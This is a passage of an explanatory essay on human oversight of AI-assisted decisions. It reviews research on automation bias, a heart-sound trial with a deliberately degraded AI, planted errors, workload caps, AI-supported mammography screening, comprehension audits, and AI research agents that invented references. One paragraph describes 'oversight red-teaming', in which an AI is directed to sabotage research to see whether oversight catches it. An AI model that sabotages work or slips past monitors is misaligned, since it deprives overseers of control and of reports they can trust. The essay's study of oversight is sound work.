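Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall scores were almost the same with and without forcing, so accuracy must have fallen when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% by a rough calculation from these averages. Forcing is still worthwhile if following wrong advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

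Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable difference among the three designs, so deciding first was not clearly better than waiting 30 seconds. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so those designs would be hard to keep in use in an office. People who enjoy demanding thinking gained more from the three designs on the harder part of the task, choosing the best replacement.

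*AI Watchdog* (2026) later reported that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs did particularly little for people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

### The heart-sound trial

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested having people with medical training decide before seeing an AI's answer, while the AI got steadily worse. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, though the researchers count all 48 as physicians. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.

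The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In the last block, those who decided first got 52.1% right, and those who saw the AI's answer first got 64.6%. These results are fairly good evidence that deciding first did not provide the protection the researchers expected. They don't show that deciding first does harm, because the gap is about one sound per person, the margin of error is roughly 14 points either way, and the two groups did about equally well over all four blocks.

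The answers people gave before seeing the AI's answers did not get worse over the session, so they had better answers and gave some of them up. Their confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the AI.

Giving way was a reasonable response to what they had been told. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If they disagree, and their mistakes are independent, the AI is right with a probability of

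(0.25 × 0.96) / (0.25 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.04) ≈ 89%

So she should usually switch. But she needs to notice when they disagree too often. She should expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 2.7 sounds in ten, compared with 7.5 in ten for an AI that is always wrong. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had got worse, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

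If a hospital recorded doctors' first answers, a computer could easily count how often they disagreed with the machine's. A rise in disagreements across all its doctors would be an early warning, whoever was right in a particular case. Having doctors decide first may therefore be more useful for monitoring a machine than for prompting doctors to reconsider, although Schlicker and colleagues did not test it for monitoring. They argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction.

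Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or at least do no worse than the person alone. In the first block, the participants did worse than the AI, and in the other three they did worse than their own unassisted answers. The trial was artificial, since real systems rarely fall to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. Real doctors also usually know more about a patient than one recording shows, and they have less time and more distractions.

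### Explanations that make checking easier

Written reasons from an AI made evaluators of innovation proposals agree with it more but did not improve their decisions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier.

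In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, they followed wrong advice as often with an explanation as without one. When the task was harder, explanations that took little effort to understand made people less likely to follow wrong advice. People also put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand.

This fits the example of the reviewer whose three-minute check cost her $3 and was worthwhile to her only if at least 1.67% of items were wrong. If an explanation cut the check to 30 seconds, the check would cost her 50 cents and remain worthwhile down to an error rate of about 0.28%.

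Page references can make it easy to check what a summary includes, but not what it leaves out. The maze experiments are also very different from office work, because anyone can see whether a route runs into a wall, while a doctor needs medical knowledge to see whether a source supports a diagnosis.

### Accountability

Reviewers may check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. Bodkin and colleagues rely on a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others to argue that people who see themselves as accountable check more and show less automation bias.

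In a flight simulator study that Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Careful pilots may be the kind of people who feel accountable, so the first finding is weaker support for a management policy of holding people accountable than it seems.

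Making people accountable worked better with students than with professional pilots. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Pilots presumably already feel responsible for the aircraft, so an experimenter can add little, while a student in a laboratory starts with almost no responsibility.

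Holding people accountable does not guarantee that they will check. Hundreds of lawyers have cited invented cases in filings for which they were personally responsible. Accountability also does not give more time to a reviewer who has 29 seconds per file.

### Planted errors

Airports have long inserted pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to keep screeners alert. The software tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. This gives the airport a catch rate for each screener and gives screeners practice and feedback on spotting weapons, which they would otherwise almost never see.

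Planting errors also changes how often people expect to find one. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 items with ten real errors and has the moderate ability to tell wrong items from right ones assumed earlier (*d* = 2). The signal-detection model predicts that she will catch about one of the ten. If the office adds 100 planted errors of similar difficulty, errors make up 10% of the items, and she should catch about five of the real ones. She would also wrongly reject about 18 correct items, compared with fewer than one before, and have 100 more items to check.

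In laboratory experiments reported in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. But short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a good threshold for deciding whether a target was present when targets became rare again. An office could try something similar by starting each day with 20 files whose answers it knows.

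The case for planting errors in AI output is that it measures how often reviewers catch them. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound trial, wants executives who claim human oversight to measure catch rates this way and to set thresholds at which the machine must defer. Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the true catch rate is plausibly between about 46% and 74%, but if they catch six of ten, it could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%.

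Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal for AI companies, called oversight red-teaming. A company would direct an AI system to sabotage the company's research, for instance by spoiling experiments, and see whether the usual oversight caught the sabotage. They note that the proposal focuses on automated oversight and doesn't test what the people understand.

Anthropic also planted errors, in the form of dangerous commands, but only once and on hired testers. Nobody appears to have published a trial that planted errors over months in the work queues of people who review AI output for a living. Such a trial would have to remove every planted error before it took effect, because a made-up benefit refusal, for example, could otherwise deny a claimant benefits.

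### Caps on workload

Regulators can limit how much people check instead of asking them to be more careful. In the United States, federal rules allow a laboratory technician to examine no more than 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, or just under five minutes per slide. Laboratories must also recheck at least 10% of the slides that technicians call normal. Congress acted in 1988 after newspapers reported that overworked technicians were missing cancers. European airport rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes of other work.

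These rules show that caps are practical, but they are weaker evidence about how many errors a cap prevents. The best evidence that time matters is still the finding that patent examiners searched less when they had less time per application. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar measures for people who oversee AI agents, including rotation and training to recognise fatigue, but have not tested them.

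With a cap on each reviewer, an office must also decide what happens to the rest of the work. In the office with 1,000 items a day, the 840 that one reviewer can't check properly must wait, go to new reviewers or pass unchecked. The office has to make this choice openly, which is an advantage over a quota, where it makes the same choice without admitting it.

Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work comes in. If work grows by 30% a year, even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones overload by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth postpones it much longer. Under his design, an office would score each submission on things a program can count, such as length and number of references, and admit only as much as its reviewers can handle. People could submit more after a waiting period tied to their identity. A large online archive of research papers has already introduced a simpler limit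 of two submissions per person per month.

In Naito's simulations, the design typically kept the load within capacity for three years longer than adding and training reviewers alone. In most of the simulations, this advantage disappeared if people found ways around the limit within about six years. Naito assumed the inputs instead of measuring them. A limit would also be much harder to justify for benefit claims than for patents, because people who have lost their income can't wait.

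### Fewer checks, better placed

Breast screening provides the strongest evidence that people can check less without missing more. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

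The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. This rate is a good test of screening because interval cancers include those the readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the earlier analyses.

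| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | |

The researchers decided in advance to accept the new method if it produced at most 20% more interval cancers. It produced 12% fewer, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more, just inside the limit. So the trial shows that the method is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better.

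Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have caused harm, so treating them would do more harm than good. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured deaths or this kind of overdiagnosis.

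The arrangement saved time by giving most scans only one reader. Two readers for every scan would mean 200 readings per 100 women. A 44% reduction leaves about 112, so roughly 12 women in 100 had a second reader. The second readings went to the scans where cancers were most common, which is also where people are less likely to miss them.

In MASAI, a person still looked at every scan, so the trial is much better evidence for dropping a second check than for dropping the only one. We also can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from choosing which scans got a second reader and how much came from the marks on the images.

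The result also depends on the software staying reliable. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a program on past scans. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10, and the older one gave 87.1% that score. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader, so a programme should test each new version before using it.

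*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists did not see the AI's result. Scans above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists.

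Here, readers decided before seeing the machine's answer, as part of ordinary clinical work. Unlike in the heart-sound trial, a meeting settled any disagreement between a reader and the machine, so a lone doctor did not have to choose between her own opinion and that of a machine said to be 96% accurate. That may be why this arrangement worked better, but nobody has compared the two directly.

### Three decisions in AI-assisted research

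Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a similar idea on AI agents that carry out social science studies. In the main experiment, agents produced 200 studies from four datasets. Half ran without human decisions, and the model wrote its own code for preparing and analysing the data. In the other half, fixed programs did this work, and a researcher had to approve the question, the method and publication. The researcher judged the question and the method before seeing the results, so the results couldn't influence those decisions.

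Three experts checked the studies for critical failures without knowing which arrangement had produced each one. They found critical failures in 72% of the studies without human decisions and 16% of those with them. Invented references or facts were the main problem in 21 studies without human decisions and three with them.

The 16% failure rate counts a study that the researcher refused to publish as a success. This makes sense for a safety check, but a researcher who refused everything would have had a failure rate of zero. A stricter measure is the number of usable studies. Only 65 of the 100 studies in the controlled group had a credible method, so at most 65 were usable. That limit is still more than twice the other group's, which was 28.

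A further 80 runs separated the human decisions from the fixed programs.

| Failure rate (20 runs each) | With human decisions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs handle the data | 20% | 35% |
| The model writes its own code | 45% | 70% |

Fixed programs alone, with no human checks, halved the failure rate from 70% to 35%. Human decisions alone reduced it to 45%. Each group had only 20 runs, so the differences are uncertain, and the fall from 35% to 20% represents just three runs.

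In one case, the agents tried to measure how a Chinese health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural people who got the insurance with urban people who didn't. The comparison works only if the two groups had been changing in the same way beforehand, and a fixed program showed that they hadn't. The AI reviewers gave this little weight at first, but it became more prominent over several rounds of review. The researcher then refused to publish. She could read the test result herself and had real power to refuse, which a caseworker approving a finished recommendation often lacks.

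Zhu and colleagues did not record how long the researchers spent on each decision or whether different researchers would have agreed. Three decisions per study are also very different from hundreds of permission requests a day. The experiment supports giving people a few decisions with good evidence for each, but it can't show how many they can make in a day before the decisions become routine.

### Comprehension audits

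In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which would test whether people at companies developing advanced AI understand the AI-assisted work they are responsible for. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns. The people responsible would then have to explain it and answer questions without AI help, as in the oral defence of a thesis.

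The auditors would expect the team to have a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behavior and how the team did the work, and to know the findings well. They would not expect anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the industry could. The team would pass if its members together understood every important part. If they failed on a part, work on it would stop, along with any release that depended on it, until they fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would be suspended from releasing anything. Teams could appeal.

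Half of the surveyed programmers said they now more often met authors who couldn't explain their own changes, which is the problem the proposal addresses. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in which AI use impaired developers' understanding of a new programming library and their ability to read and debug code.

Audits could affect behaviour even if they covered only some contributions. If auditors picked 5% of contributions at random, a team that made 20 a year would have a 64% chance of being audited at least once that year, and knowing this would give the team a reason to read its own code.

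But no company has tried such audits, and nobody has measured what they cost or whether they reduce errors. Someone who can explain a design may still have missed a fault in one line of it. The auditors would need enough expertise to recognise a confident but wrong explanation. The requirement that they be independent is essential, because a company facing a delayed release would have a strong reason to press them for a pass.

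### Handing a check over openly

Some researchers think organisations should stop trying to repair certain human checks. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Nicholson Price's proposal that developers test medical AI with minimal supervision by clinicians, and that experts audit random samples once it is in use. Systems that work without a specialist could reach patients who can't get an appointment with one.

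In several results that support this view, people made the outcome worse. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, participants would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that experienced doctors sometimes reject correct advice because it contradicts their first impression.

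Regulators have already allowed AI to work without a human check on some narrow tasks. Sánchez reports a trial in which a program screened 900 people with diabetes for eye damage, without a specialist re-reading the images at the point of care. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without eye damage, which met the American regulator's targets. It missed about one case in eight, so whether to use it depends on how many of these people would otherwise have seen a specialist.

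The argument for removing a check is strongest when the right answer eventually becomes known, as it does with many cancers. An organisation can then compare the machine alone with the people it would replace, on the same kind of cases. Tests on written diagnostic cases are weaker evidence than tests on patients, because someone has already selected and written down the relevant facts.

People also have to keep checking a sample. Sánchez cites a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that performed poorly when outside researchers tested it at a hospital that was already using it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

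Checking a small random sample can detect a drop in an AI's accuracy better than having people review every case. If a hospital checked 20 random heart sounds against reliable diagnoses and investigated whenever the AI got five or more wrong, it would have a 95% chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60%. The chance of a false alarm while accuracy was still 90% would be only 4%. Most of the participants who listened to every sound failed to notice that the AI had got worse. But this method needs a reliable answer for each sampled case, and for many decisions about welfare or children's safety nobody ever gets one.

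Even when a machine is more accurate on average, people it wrongly refuses need a way to reach someone who can review the evidence and change the decision. Robodebt left recipients to check the evidence themselves. Testing the system against the old manual decisions would have exposed its averaging error before the first letter went out.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, which limits how far organisations can go in replacing human checks. They can decide for themselves about other systems, as Anthropic did when it replaced most approval requests with a classifier. Replacing checks openly changes who answers for mistakes. Once an insurer announces that a program denies claims, patients can challenge the program and the company's reasons for trusting it. They would first have to discover that nobody read their file if a doctor signed each denial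 after 1.2 seconds.
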